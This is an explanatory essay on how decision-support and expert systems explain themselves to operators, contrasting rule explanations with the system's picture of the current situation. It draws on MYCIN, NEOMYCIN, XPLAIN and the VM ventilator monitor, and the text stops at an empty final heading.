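# Explanation facilities and situation awareness in decision-support systems for operators

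## What an operator can be shown: rules, reasoning and the current situation

A decision-support system is software that assesses a situation and recommends, ranks or takes actions for a person who is responsible for the result. Engineers call that person an operator when he or she is in charge of a process already under way, such as ventilating a patient, flying an aircraft, steering a ship or running a chemical plant. Some operators do most of the work by hand and get occasional advice. Others watch automation do nearly all of it and step in when it goes wrong. Both have to judge, often many times in a shift, whether to follow the software. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

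Designers can give the operator two different things to judge by. The first is the software's general rules, together with the steps that led from them to a particular piece of advice. A component that answers questions about these rules and steps is called an explanation facility. The second is the situation model, which is what the software currently treats as true of the case at hand, such as a tank level or an altitude, along with the instrument and time of the reading. People easily confuse the two because a decent answer to "why did it recommend that?" contains some of each. When a sensor breaks, however, the software can apply its rules correctly to a false reading, so the reasoning is sound but the situation model is wrong.

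### One consultation, or a process that keeps moving

Some advisory programs, such as MYCIN, which gave medical advice on infections, deal with a case once. The user types in the facts, and the program works through its rules and reaches a conclusion. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues divide such a program's knowledge into static knowledge, which is there at the start of every consultation, and dynamic knowledge, which consists of the facts about one problem and whatever the program has deduced from them.

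The case changes little during a consultation of this kind. A laboratory result, for example, stays the same while the physician reads the screen. The user typed in the facts and so knows what information the program has, and there is usually time to ask about the conclusion before anyone acts on it.

Sensors supply most of the facts in an operator's system, and the operator may not know which facts the software is using. The process keeps changing while the software calculates, and it also changes when someone follows the software's advice. A recommendation can therefore be correct at 10:00 and wrong at 10:05, even with no error in the rules, because the data behind it are five minutes old.

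Time also limits how much an operator can read. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review of research on people working with AI systems, distinguishes display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, which gives information about the logic behind past actions. The committee thinks that when events move fast, explanations mostly improve the operator's understanding for next time, while the decision at hand depends on the live display. This is a judgement rather than a research finding, and the committee also reports a dissenting view that people in demanding military settings may have no attention to spare for evaluating the system, and would then have to gain that understanding from training beforehand or review afterwards.

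### Situation awareness

An operator who is doing the job well knows more than the readings, and this is usually called situation awareness. In 1988 the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley published the definition that the National Academies use. It has three levels: perceiving the elements in the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and predicting their status in the near future.

Take the officer on a ship's bridge at night.

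- **Level 1, perception.** The officer sees a radar echo four nautical miles off to starboard, on a bearing that is not changing.
- **Level 2, comprehension.** A steady bearing with a shrinking range means a collision course, and since the other vessel is crossing from starboard, the officer's own ship has to give way.
- **Level 3, projection.** At a closing speed of 20 knots the two ships will meet in 12 minutes.

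Other parts of situation awareness can fail even when perception is perfect. An officer who sees a radar echo clearly but mistakes it for an anchored barge has a comprehension problem, which a sharper radar picture may not fix.

Automation becomes part of the situation, so the operator has to be aware of both the sea and what the software has registered about it. The National Academies include "the information known by the system" in what people need to be aware of. They also distinguish situation models, which need constant updating, from the "more static and general mental models" that people carry from day to day, such as a sense of how the autopilot generally behaves. Reading a system's rules improves these general models but does little to help the operator know what is happening now.

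### The parts of a rule-based system

The distinction is easiest to see in software whose rules are written out. For example, a program might advise a plant operator when to close the inlet valve on a storage tank.

Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, list three components of a rule-based system: a set of rules, a data base and an interpreter. The set of rules, or rule base, holds general if-then statements, such as "if the level is above 90%, close the inlet". The data base, which many textbooks call working memory, holds the facts of the case, such as "level = 95%". The interpreter, or inference engine, compares the conditions of the rules with the contents of working memory, picks a rule that matches and carries out its action. The action usually changes working memory, and the cycle begins again. The *CLIPS 6.0 User's Guide*, the manual of a tool for building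 expert systems, calls the same three components the knowledge-base, fact-list and inference engine. A rule trace is a record of which rules the engine tried or used in reaching a conclusion.

The engine chooses each rule by checking the whole of working memory, so it can respond to any change recorded there, potentially within a single cycle. Davis and King describe these systems as "sensitive to any change in the entire environment", but that is true only of the environment as working memory records it. They describe the data base more carefully, as a collection of symbols "intended to reflect the state of the world". If the liquid in the tank falls and the entry "level = 95%" is not updated, the engine will keep running its cycle without responding to the drop.

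### Advice as a function of an estimate

A little notation helps here. Write *s* for the true situation, in this case the actual level of the liquid. Neither the operator nor the software has *s* directly. The software receives observations *o*, such as sensor readings, and forms from them an estimate *ŝ*. It then applies its rules, which amount to a function *g* from situations to actions:

*s* → *o* → *ŝ* → *g*(*ŝ*)

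The advice is *g*(*ŝ*). The rules operate on the estimate and never on the tank.

Safety engineers make much the same distinction. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, describes every controller as having a control algorithm, which determines its actions, and a process model, which represents its internal beliefs and which feedback helps to update. For a human operator, procedures correspond to *g* and the mental model corresponds to *ŝ*. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sort the functions that a designer might automate into information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Acquisition and analysis produce *ŝ*, and *g* determines which action is selected.

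Let *g\** be a sound rule, the one a competent engineer would endorse. Advice is right when *g*(*ŝ*) = *g\**(*s*), where *s* is the true state. The *STPA Handbook* likewise requires analysts to describe a dangerous action by the true state. For an automatic brake, they should write that it brakes during a normal takeoff, not that it brakes when it has wrongly estimated that the aircraft is landing. The wrong estimate is one possible cause of the danger, and there may be others.

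Advice can therefore be wrong because of an error in *g*, *ŝ*, or both. For the tank, suppose that closing above 90% is sound, but one version of the program has the threshold mistyped as 98%.

| Rule *g* | Estimate *ŝ* | True level *s* | Advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (90%) | 95%, correct | 95% | Close the inlet | Right |
| Faulty (98%) | 95%, correct | 95% | None | Wrong: the tank keeps filling |
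| Sound (90%) | 95%, wrong | 60% | Close the inlet | Wrong: the tank loses its supply for no reason |
| Faulty (98%) | 95%, wrong | 60% | None | Right, by luck |
| Faulty (98%) | 60%, wrong | 95% | None | Wrong, and repairing one fault alone will not help |

When a wrong rule and a wrong estimate cancel out, the valve stays open as it should, and nobody has any reason to look for a fault. If an engineer then corrects the threshold to 90%, the advice becomes wrong because the estimate is still wrong, and people will probably blame the correction. A wrong estimate can also be harmless when the rule is sound. If the true level is 97% and the software estimates 95%, the inlet should close either way. So a run of good advice is rather weak evidence that the software has the situation right.

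An estimate can depart from reality by several routes, and the *STPA Handbook* lists four:

- The feedback may be incorrect, as when a level sensor sticks.
- It may be correct and the controller may misinterpret or ignore it. In one of the manual's worked scenarios, the wheel-speed signal of a landing aircraft drops to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is operating. The brake controller takes the aircraft to have stopped, and does not brake.
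- It may arrive late or never, which is worse if the software fills the gap with a default value.
- The design may not include the necessary feedback at all. A program that infers the tank level from how long the valve has been open, with no sensor to check against, is in this position.

The line between *g* and *ŝ* is not always clear. A controller may fail to brake because it assumes that its last brake command worked and the aircraft is already braking. The handbook classes this as a flaw in the algorithm, though it could equally be called a false estimate. The handbook also includes beliefs about how a process responds over time in the process model, although they hold from case to case much as rules do. Designers have to settle how to classify such mistakes, but what matters to the operator on shift is whether the value currently in use is correct.

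### A stuck sensor, seen through two displays

Suppose the tank now has two level sensors. Sensor A is stuck at 95%, while sensor B correctly reads 60%. The program takes its level from sensor A, applies the sound rule, and advises the operator to close the inlet. A pump draws 1% of the tank's capacity every minute, so with the inlet closed, the tank runs dry in an hour. Sensor A still reads 95% throughout, so the program keeps advising the operator to leave the inlet closed.

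Suppose the operator asks for the reason and is shown the rule "Close the inlet when the level is above 90%." The operator can check the threshold and the action against the plant's procedures, and will find both correct. A fuller rule trace would add the fact that satisfied the condition, "level is 95%". This is better because an operator who has just seen the tank itself a little over half full can object. An operator who has only the screen will find nothing to object to, since the rule is true and the action follows from it and the stated level.

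A display of the estimate, its source and its age might read: "Level 95%, from sensor A, unchanged for 3 hours. Sensor B: 60%, changed 20 seconds ago." The operator can see that the estimate relies on one sensor, that another reads 35 points lower, and that sensor A's reading has not changed during three hours of filling and pumping. At least one sensor must be wrong, but the display does not prove which. The operator still has to work that out before touching the valve, by judging whether sensor A's constant reading is plausible, looking at the tank, or adding up the flow in and out.

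The wording of the age matters because a stuck sensor can go on transmitting. A label such as "updated 1 second ago" would then be accurate but would reassure the operator about a dead reading, whereas the time since the value last changed would reveal the fault. The case for showing source and age is supported by the National Academies' list of what makes data uncertain, which includes sensor reliability, conflict between data and timeliness. The tank display covers all three. The National Academies also list uncertainty about how the system interprets its data, what will happen next and whether an action will work. A diagnosis needs much more interpretation than a tank level, so a sensor's name and a timestamp would not be enough there.

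It would be simpler to have the program compare the two sensors and sound an alarm at a gap of 35 points, and a real plant should have such an alarm. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a set of design requirements from the US aviation regulator, calls for automation to keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure or degradation. The tank program can meet the requirement about function and output while misleading the operator, but it cannot report the failure because nothing in it detects one. An automation error that triggers no alarm is called a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in partly automated cars, where most explanations of what the car will do next assume that it perceives the road accurately, which may be untrue in a silent failure.

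Displaying the rule helps even less when the fault is reversed. If sensor A sticks at 60% while the liquid climbs past 90%, the rule does not fire, so the operator gets no advice and nothing on the screen prompts them to ask for a reason. A permanent display of the estimate would still show its three-hour-old reading.

The estimate display also has a limitation, in that it can't reveal a mistake in the rule. If someone mistypes the threshold as 98% and the tank is at 95%, the display correctly shows two sensors in agreement and a fresh value while the tank keeps filling. The operator can find the mistake only by reading the rule.

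An operator also needs some independent view of the process to check an estimate. The National Academies observe that people and AI systems have very different sensors and sources of input, and treat this as a cause of mismatches between them. The same difference makes it useful to compare their estimates. If the operator's only view of the tank is a dial driven by sensor A, the operator and the software will agree on 95% whether or not the sensor is right.

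A display of the rule addresses whether closing the inlet is the right thing to do whenever the level is above 90%. An engineer can settle that months ahead, and the answer remains valid. A display of the estimate helps the operator judge whether the level is above 90% now, which nobody can settle in advance because the answer is out of date within minutes. Since *g* is the same function whatever the value of *s*, the text of the rule is the same with the tank at 95% as at 60%, and an operator cannot tell from it which is the case.

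## How expert systems explain their rules

An expert system gives advice in a narrow field by applying rules that specialists have supplied. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to help physicians identify infections and choose antibiotics, and its way of explaining advice became the standard one. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, traces this method to a debugging aid that printed an English translation of whichever rule the program was working on. The builders then extended it for physicians, hoping to make the program's decisions "acceptable, justifiable, and instructive", as Scott and colleagues put it. An explanation can achieve one of these aims while failing at another.

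### Rules built from templates

MYCIN's programmers assembled every rule from a set of 60 building blocks in the programming language Lisp. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism's Gram stain (a dye test that divides bacteria into two groups) is negative and the organism is a coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*.

Each building block has a template with blanks. The block that records a conclusion has blanks for the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the premise and the strength of the rule. To print Rule 009 in English, the program fills the blanks with stock phrases. Nobody has to write a description of each rule, and the program can immediately print any new rule an expert makes from the same blocks. The templates also make the rules searchable. To find every rule that could identify *Neisseria*, the program takes its stored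 list of rules about identity and keeps those with *Neisseria* as the value.

The printed text comes from the same rule that the interpreter runs, so it always matches that rule. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a simpler alternative, canned text, which a programmer writes by hand and attaches to each part of a program. If someone later changes the code without updating the text, the explanation will no longer match the program.

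The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the expert would believe the conclusion if the premise were certain. If the premise is itself uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the factor by the certainty of the premise. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, the combined factor is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so more evidence raises the total but never takes it past 1. In one consultation, the factor for *E. coli* was 0.47 before Rule 084 succeeded and 0.55 afterwards. The rule must have contributed about 0.15, since 0.47 + 0.15 × 0.53 is roughly 0.55.

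Certainty factors look like probabilities but aren't. For a single organism, MYCIN listed *E. coli* at 0.74, *Bacteroides* at 0.7, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* at 0.4 and five more candidates with lower factors. These add up to about 2.5, whereas the probabilities of rival identities could not add up to more than 1. William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, observes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) that the factors in rules about causes generally mix probability with costs and benefits. A physician who reads "0.8" therefore can't tell whether the expert thought an organism likely or dangerous to overlook.

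### WHY climbs the goals and HOW descends them

MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looks up the rules that could settle the goal, and each unknown condition in those rules becomes a new goal. If a goal has no rules, as with the result of a Gram stain, the program asks the physician. It records every goal, the questions it asked, the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why. This record is MYCIN's form of the rule trace. Scott and colleagues call it the history tree because each new goal sits below the rule that raised it.

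Two commands let the physician move around the tree during a consultation. In Scott and colleagues' example, the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY.

The program first prints its interpretation of the question, because "why" alone could mean several things. It then gives the goal one level up, which the answer will help to determine, namely the category of the organism. Below that it prints Rule 037, with the conditions already established listed separately from those still to be established. The established conditions are that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The remaining condition is that the patient caught the infection outside hospital. If so, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family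 that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

Typing WHY again makes the program explain the next level of its reasoning. The organism's category helps determine its identity through Rule 003. The program has established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. Under the rule, if the organism also matches a member of its category in a property called air conformation, there is evidence of strength 0.9 that the organism is that member.

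HOW traces the reasoning in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to its source. The program numbers each line of its answers, so the physician can type HOW 1.3 to ask where "facultative" came from. The program cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (able to grow only without oxygen). If the physician types HOW 1.1 to ask about the Gram stain, the program replies, "You said so [question 11]."

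A WHY answer contains a list of established facts as well as a rule. These facts are a small part of the situation model, and a physician who disagrees with one has learned something useful. The first WHY answer gives three properties of one organism but nothing about any other organism, the patient's other illnesses or the drugs already given. The physician has to ask to see any facts, and then sees only those that one rule needs.

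The list also omits some of what is in the record. "Facultative" appears among the established facts with no number attached, and the physician has to ask HOW to see the 0.2 for anaerobic. A physician who asks only WHY will mistake a fairly strong inference for a settled fact.

### Questions about the rules and questions about the patient

MYCIN has a separate component, the general question answerer, for questions typed in English. Its crude language processing uses a dictionary of about 1,400 words to reduce the question to root terms, then about 50 patterns to sort it by type. This works because physicians discussing infections use a narrow vocabulary.

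Some questions concern static knowledge, which is the same for every patient, such as whether blood is normally sterile or what dose of streptomycin the program generally recommends. Questions about dynamic knowledge must name an object in the consultation, such as ORGANISM-1, so the program can tell that they are about this case. The physician can ask what value a fact has, how the program arrived at that value or used it, why the program never looked for it, or what a particular rule contributed.

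MYCIN can answer questions about why it did not reach a conclusion or use a piece of information. When a physician asks why it ruled out streptococcus, the program finds Rule 033, the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and reports that the rule failed because it requires a coccus and this organism is a rod. When a physician asks about the patient's blood count, the program reports that it never needed to check whether the results were available, and names the rule that would have required them. This is about as close as MYCIN comes to disclosing a gap in its information about the patient, and the physician must already suspect the gap to ask about it.

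The system also provides no overview, so the physician must ask about each organism and compare the answers by eye to learn whether two have the same identity.

### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

In the late 1970s Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He expected this to be routine engineering, since MYCIN already had the rules and could explain them. GUIDON didn't work well, and *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes the exchange that showed him why.

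A student suggested that *Neisseria meningitidis* might be causing an infection and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. Yet MYCIN had a rule connecting *Neisseria* with patients between 15 and 55. The rule had other conditions, which MYCIN had not finished checking, and nothing in it marked age as the medically relevant one. In another rule, being over 17 and an alcoholic suggests *Diplococcus*. Age has no medical role in that rule, whose author included it so that the program would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic. The two age conditions look alike in print, and a WHY answer would present them the same way.

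Clancey's best-known example is a MYCIN rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight (under seven in his later accounts). He understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct. MYCIN could print the rule on request but could not give the reason for it.

He sorted the missing knowledge into support, structure and strategy. Support is the reason the rule is true. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, which people don't want. Structure is the rule's place among other rules. Age, like pregnancy, is one of several facts about a patient that can count against a drug. Strategy determines when the rule comes up. A physician who hears that a patient is four years old thinks of withholding tetracycline only later, when choosing a treatment.

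The support for a rule matters most to someone who has to decide whether to follow it. Clancey points out that a physician who knows the reason for a rule can break it knowing what the consequences will be. If tetracycline is the only drug available and the child may die without it, stained teeth are acceptable. A physician couldn't tell from the rule alone whether the harm is cosmetic or fatal.

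How much support is enough is less clear. Each step in the tetracycline argument rests on a finer one, and the chain soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Experts cannot always supply the steps. Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. An explanation can also satisfy people without being true. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to a bacterial infection because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited that mechanism, but it still helps students remember the rule, which is sound.

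The lack of strategy could also make MYCIN's questions hard for users to follow. The program tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which Clancey calls "completely arbitrary". In one consultation it asked about alcoholism, hospital infection, epiglottitis, ear infection, and then whether the patient had ever had the spleen removed. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen both concerned *Diplococcus*. A physician would naturally look for a line of thought connecting all five questions, but there was none.

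### NEOMYCIN: explaining the order of the questions

Clancey's group rebuilt the program as NEOMYCIN, with the method of diagnosis separate from the medical facts. They taped classes taught by Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford for his teaching, and took much of the method from him. Beckett's advice to students hardly mentioned medicine. For example, he told them to start with a few general questions before "zeroing in".

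*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes NEOMYCIN, whose method consists of 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules, which are rules for choosing what to do next. None of them mentions a disease or a symptom. The program fills in the medical details during a consultation and records which metarule started which task.

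Asking WHY now takes the user up through the tasks. In the published example, a 42-year-old woman called Mary has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea, and the program asks how severe the headache is. It explains that it is characterizing the information it has just received and developing the "differential", the list of diagnoses still being considered. It then asks about fever to decide whether Mary has an infection, because the two are strongly associated. Ten questions later it asks about granulomas, small clusters of immune cells, to decide whether she has tuberculosis. The fever and granuloma questions come from the same task, so a student who reads both explanations can see the same method applied to different diseases.

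HOW lists what the program has done, what it is doing and what it will do next. For tuberculosis, the program had applied rules about risk factors, neurological signs and weakened immunity, was applying one about granulomas, and would then consider what any new finding implied. HOW forecasts the program's next steps, not how the patient will fare over the next day.

In trials that Hasling and colleagues mention only briefly, people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate a strategic explanation. NEOMYCIN also did little to explain the support for its rules. Clancey steered his interviews with physicians away from what he called "the bottomless pit of support explanations". The program did keep an explicit list of candidate diagnoses, which was a step towards what he later called the situation-specific model. That model is an account of one patient's illness.

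### XPLAIN: recovering the reasons

Swartout's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dealt with support directly. His example was a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. Too much digitalis can increase "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can set off a fatal rhythm. Low blood potassium and high blood calcium also increase automaticity, so a patient with either should get less of the drug.

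The old version of the program adjusted for high calcium but could not justify doing so. If a physician asked why it needed the calcium level, it displayed a message saying that the top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. A fuller printout showed that if calcium was above 10, the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added an entry to a list of reasons. Neither explanation included automaticity. The programmer had known about it, but the code could run without it.

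Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and record how it did so. His system, XPLAIN, starts with two bodies of knowledge. A domain model holds causal facts, for example that low potassium increases automaticity. A set of domain principles holds general methods, such as giving less of a drug when the patient has a condition that worsens its harmful effects. XPLAIN's automatic programmer matches this principle with the facts, finds that low potassium and high calcium both fit, and writes code to check for each. The record of these steps, called the refinement structure, supplies the justifications.

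When a physician asks why the new version requests the potassium level, it gives the whole chain from low potassium through automaticity to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm, and adds that it will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks about calcium, the answer is shorter and refers back to the potassium explanation.

Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, describes a similar, later framework from the University of Southern California. Its designers noticed that users often already accept the general principles and want to know why a particular finding matters in the current case. The framework therefore records how each principle became a specific action.

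This explains the rules, *g*, better, but it does not help with the estimate, *ŝ*. In Swartout's example, the physician reads the potassium explanation before typing the value, 3.7, so the explanation cannot help anyone judge whether 3.7 is right.

In 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to try a program that predated XPLAIN and to say their questions aloud. Some asked about its methods, some wanted its actions justified, and others were unsure what the program's questions meant. One had a patient whose kidney function was abnormal but not getting worse, and did not know whether to enter it as stable. Swartout was in the room and could say that it counted as stable. A user working alone might have entered "unstable", and the program would then have reasoned correctly from a wrong description of the patient. Swartout states that XPLAIN does not address this type of question. The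 trial was informal and had no formal analysis, but it showed that users can misunderstand what a program is asking, which a better explanation of its rules would not fix.

### Clancey's second thoughts

Clancey (1993) looked back at the tetracycline paper a decade later in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. He thought that the division into strategy, structure and support had held up, but he was much less happy with the idea of knowledge behind it. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now wrote that a more accurate label would have described the rules as the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

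Clancey had thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. He later saw it as a design rationale, which explains why the builders preferred the rule to an earlier one, given how people had been using the program. If circumstances change, any number of arguments for or against the rule may be possible.

He also regretted having treated explanation as something passed from expert to program to user. That view left out how the rules relate to "the unformalized world of medical practice", which he came to consider essential for students to know. If he could begin again, he would give students MYCIN itself, show them some cases it handled well, and challenge them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed. This would teach them something about where the rules stop working, which WHY answers do not include.

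### What explanations do to the people who read them

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared three kinds of explanation: a trace of the system's reasoning, a justification and an account of its strategy. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for auditing that offered these explanations. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification did the most to change their attitudes. The ranking is tentative because the sample was small, but it fits Clancey's complaint about the tetracycline rule.

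Acceptance is a flawed measure of an explanation, because a justification that made bad advice as persuasive as good advice would score well while undermining calibrated reliance. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to carry over to other fields where decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields, users are least likely to notice that a persuasive explanation has led to a wrong conclusion. Southwick suggests a better test, which is whether the explanation enables the user to act on the conclusion or refute it.

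There is other evidence that users' ratings are an unreliable guide. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* also found that justifications strongly influenced what people thought of a system. People even rated it easier to use, although the justifications did not change its ease of use. If people find the same controls easier because the advice comes with reasons, their good opinion is weak evidence that they have understood the advice.

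The same experiment compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to request. Having to press even a single key may have affected whether users looked at an explanation. That is discouraging for a facility like MYCIN's, in which the physician must type WHY, read a rule, pick out a doubtful line and type HOW.

Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, notes that explanation is common in conversations between people, but computer users seldom request it. This was true even in experiments where a person secretly played the part of the computer, so poor software cannot be the only reason. Users may not expect a useful answer, or may find it odd to question a machine. Gilbert's main suggestion is that people want an explanation when something surprises them, and ask the system only after failing to explain the surprise themselves.

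It is reasonable for users to ask for an explanation only when the advice surprises them, and it usually saves time. But this fails when the user shares the system's mistake. For example, if a tank sensor is stuck and also drives the operator's only dial, the operator and the system rely on the same false reading. The advice then doesn't surprise the operator, who never asks to see the trace of the rules behind it.

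### Debugging, teaching and auditing

The person who wrote the rules is best placed to use a rule trace. Gilbert explains that a trace shows rules with the details of one case filled in, so a reader must already know the general rules to judge what the program would do with another case. In an example from Scott and colleagues, a user asks why MYCIN did not apply Rule 112, and the program prints a loop. To find the organism's identity, it needed an earlier organism's identity, which depended on the organism's oxygen requirement, which depended on the category, and Rule 112 needed the original identity to find the category. This report would be very clear to a programmer but of little use to a physician treating a patient.

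Students need more than the trace, and explanations of rules suit them because they have time to read and can use what they learn with later patients. Clancey wrote a small program that restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation of the rule about alcoholism was that alcoholics can breathe secretions carrying organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defences are weaker. A student who understands this can apply it to patients the rule's author never considered.

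Because the history tree is complete, an auditor reviewing a past decision can trace every conclusion to a numbered rule or a numbered answer. Some printed rules also carry their author's name. After a bad prescription, the auditor could follow the tree to the facts the program used and compare them with the patient's chart.

The chart is essential to that review because the tree ends at the physician's typed answers. Suppose the physician who answered question 11 had been reading another patient's Gram stain. Rule 037 would still be medically sound, and every WHY would still lead correctly from one goal to the next. HOW 1.1 would still return "You said so", which would be true but would not reveal that the program was reasoning about the wrong organism.

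## How a system represents the case in front of it

If a patient's condition changed after a MYCIN consultation, the physician could start a new one with updated answers, but the program then lost the earlier results. Starting over is tolerable for choosing an antibiotic, but it would be of little use beside a ventilator, where a patient can get worse in minutes and the nurses have no time to type.

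The Ventilator Manager (VM) was a Stanford program for intensive care. *Representation of Dynamic Clinical Knowledge* (Fagan, Kunz and colleagues, 1979) presented it as work in progress. VM kept MYCIN's if-then rules. MYCIN represented its patient as a list of answers, and VM's situation model added a running record of the stage of treatment the patient had reached and the measurements to expect at that stage.

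### What VM keeps on record

The patients were recovering from heart surgery at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, and most needed a machine to breathe for them until the effects of the operation wore off. Staff then withdrew the help in stages, and VM has names for these stages. In volume ventilation, the machine delivers a fixed volume of air with each breath. In controlled mandatory ventilation (CMV), it does all the work of breathing at fixed intervals. In assist mode, it responds when the patient tries to inhale. Next, the staff disconnect the machine and fit a T-piece, a connector that feeds oxygen to the tube in the patient's airway. If the patient breathes well enough alone, they remove the tube. Many patients have to go back a stage and try again.

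Fagan, Kunz and colleagues report in *Extensions to the Rule-Based Formalism for a Monitoring Task* that VM receives more than 30 measurements every 2 to 10 minutes, or about 5,000 values per patient per day. It keeps roughly an hour of raw measurements in memory. For anything older, it relies on its own conclusions, stored with their start and end times. For example, after 120 minutes with one patient, it had recorded the circulation as stable from minute 2 to minute 8, briefly at minute 82, and from minute 99 to minute 110.

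Each measurement is also valid for only a limited time. A respiration rate is valid for 15 minutes, so a value last updated at minute 82 expires at minute 97. After that, a rule that needs the rate must get a new value or treat the rate as unknown. VM thus checks the age of a reading itself, but this check would not detect a stuck sensor like the one on the storage tank.

### Five steps for each new set of measurements

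Whenever new data arrive, VM works through five groups of rules in a fixed order.

1. It checks whether each measurement is reasonable or spurious, and bars the spurious ones from any further inference.
2. It determines the patient's stage of therapy.
3. If the stage has changed, it replaces the expected range of each measurement.
4. It assesses the patient's physiology, including heart rate, circulation, ventilation and oxygen supply.
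5. It compares the patient's progress with the long-term goals of treatment, chiefly getting the patient off the machine, and may suggest a change.

The last three steps depend on the stage that VM determines in step 2. VM infers the stage from the measurements instead of asking a nurse, because the designers wanted to avoid interrupting the staff. The rules that detect a change between volume ventilation, CMV and assist use respiration rate, for example. The stage is an estimate, like the level in the tank, but no single sensor measures it.

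VM also cannot assume that the staff have followed its last suggestion. They may disagree with it, have information it lacks, or decide to wait. Fagan and colleagues mention that staff put off some T-piece trials because they were worried about disturbing the patient in the next bed. VM therefore records the stage the patient is in separately from the stage it would recommend.

### One reading, two meanings

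The reason for all this care over the stage is that the same number can be alarming in one stage and ordinary in another. One of VM's measurements is the carbon dioxide in the air the patient breathes out. When a patient goes onto controlled ventilation, VM sets these limits:

| Expired carbon dioxide | VM's classification under controlled ventilation |
|---|---|
| Below 22 | Very low |
| 22 to 28 | Low |
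| 28 to 42 | Acceptable (ideal from 30 to 35) |
| 42 to 50 | High |
| Above 50 | Very high |

When the ventilator does all the breathing, a carbon dioxide reading of 45 is high and suggests that the patient is getting too little air (hypoventilation). Once the patient is off the ventilator, some carbon dioxide builds up because the patient cannot exhale all that the body produces, so VM raises the upper limit. If the new limit were 48, for example, a reading of 45 would be acceptable.

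In the notation used for the tank, the estimate *ŝ* now has two parts, a stage and a reading. The advice *g*(CMV, 45) can differ from *g*(T-piece, 45) even though the function and the reading are the same.

VM's rules contain very few of these numbers. A typical condition is "heart rate is acceptable", and separate rules define "acceptable" for each stage. This saves the designers from writing every rule several times and makes the rules easier to read, but also less informative about the case. A printed rule with the condition "expired carbon dioxide is high" includes neither the current limit nor the stage that set it. It lists the stages in which it applies, but that list is the same for every patient.

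The stage also affects the threshold for changing therapy. Clinicians dislike switching a patient back and forth, so VM suggests moving from assist to the T-piece when measurements are within acceptable limits, but suggests going back only when a measurement is very high or very low. When a measurement is outside the acceptable limits but not extreme, VM recommends keeping the patient at the current stage.

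### When VM has the wrong stage

Suppose the staff move a patient from CMV through assist to the T-piece, and VM detects neither change. The carbon dioxide reading of 45 is accurate and no cause for concern in this patient.

Step 1 passes the reading as reasonable. Step 2 leaves the stage at CMV. Expectations stay in force until VM recognizes a new stage, so step 3 leaves the upper limit at 42. Step 4 therefore classes the reading as high, and VM may conclude that the patient is hypoventilating. Step 5 checks only the therapy rules for CMV, so VM may suggest changes to a machine that is no longer connected, and it never reaches the T-piece stage's rule for deciding whether to take the tube out.

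Every sensor in this example works and every rule is sound. A trace of the rules would show a reading of 45, its classification as high and a conclusion of hypoventilation, with each step following from the last. The error is in one word, "CMV", and a physician could study the trace for some time without finding it.

The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous. If VM wrongly records that the patient is on the T-piece while the ventilator is still doing all the breathing, an accurate reading of 45 falls within the limit raised for that phase. The staff then get no warning that the ventilator may be delivering too little air.

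VM cannot re-evaluate its past conclusions, so a false period of hypoventilation stays in the record even after the stage is corrected, and rules about the patient's history can use it. Fagan and colleagues describe this limitation in connection with blood samples. The laboratory takes 20 to 30 minutes to analyse a sample, and the patient may have changed stage by the time the result arrives. VM cannot go back to the time of the sample and work forward again. In *Reasoning with Time Dependent Data*, Russ (1993) developed a mechanism that tracks how data depend on one another over time, so that monitoring programs can handle information that arrives late and out of order.

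### What VM showed to clinicians

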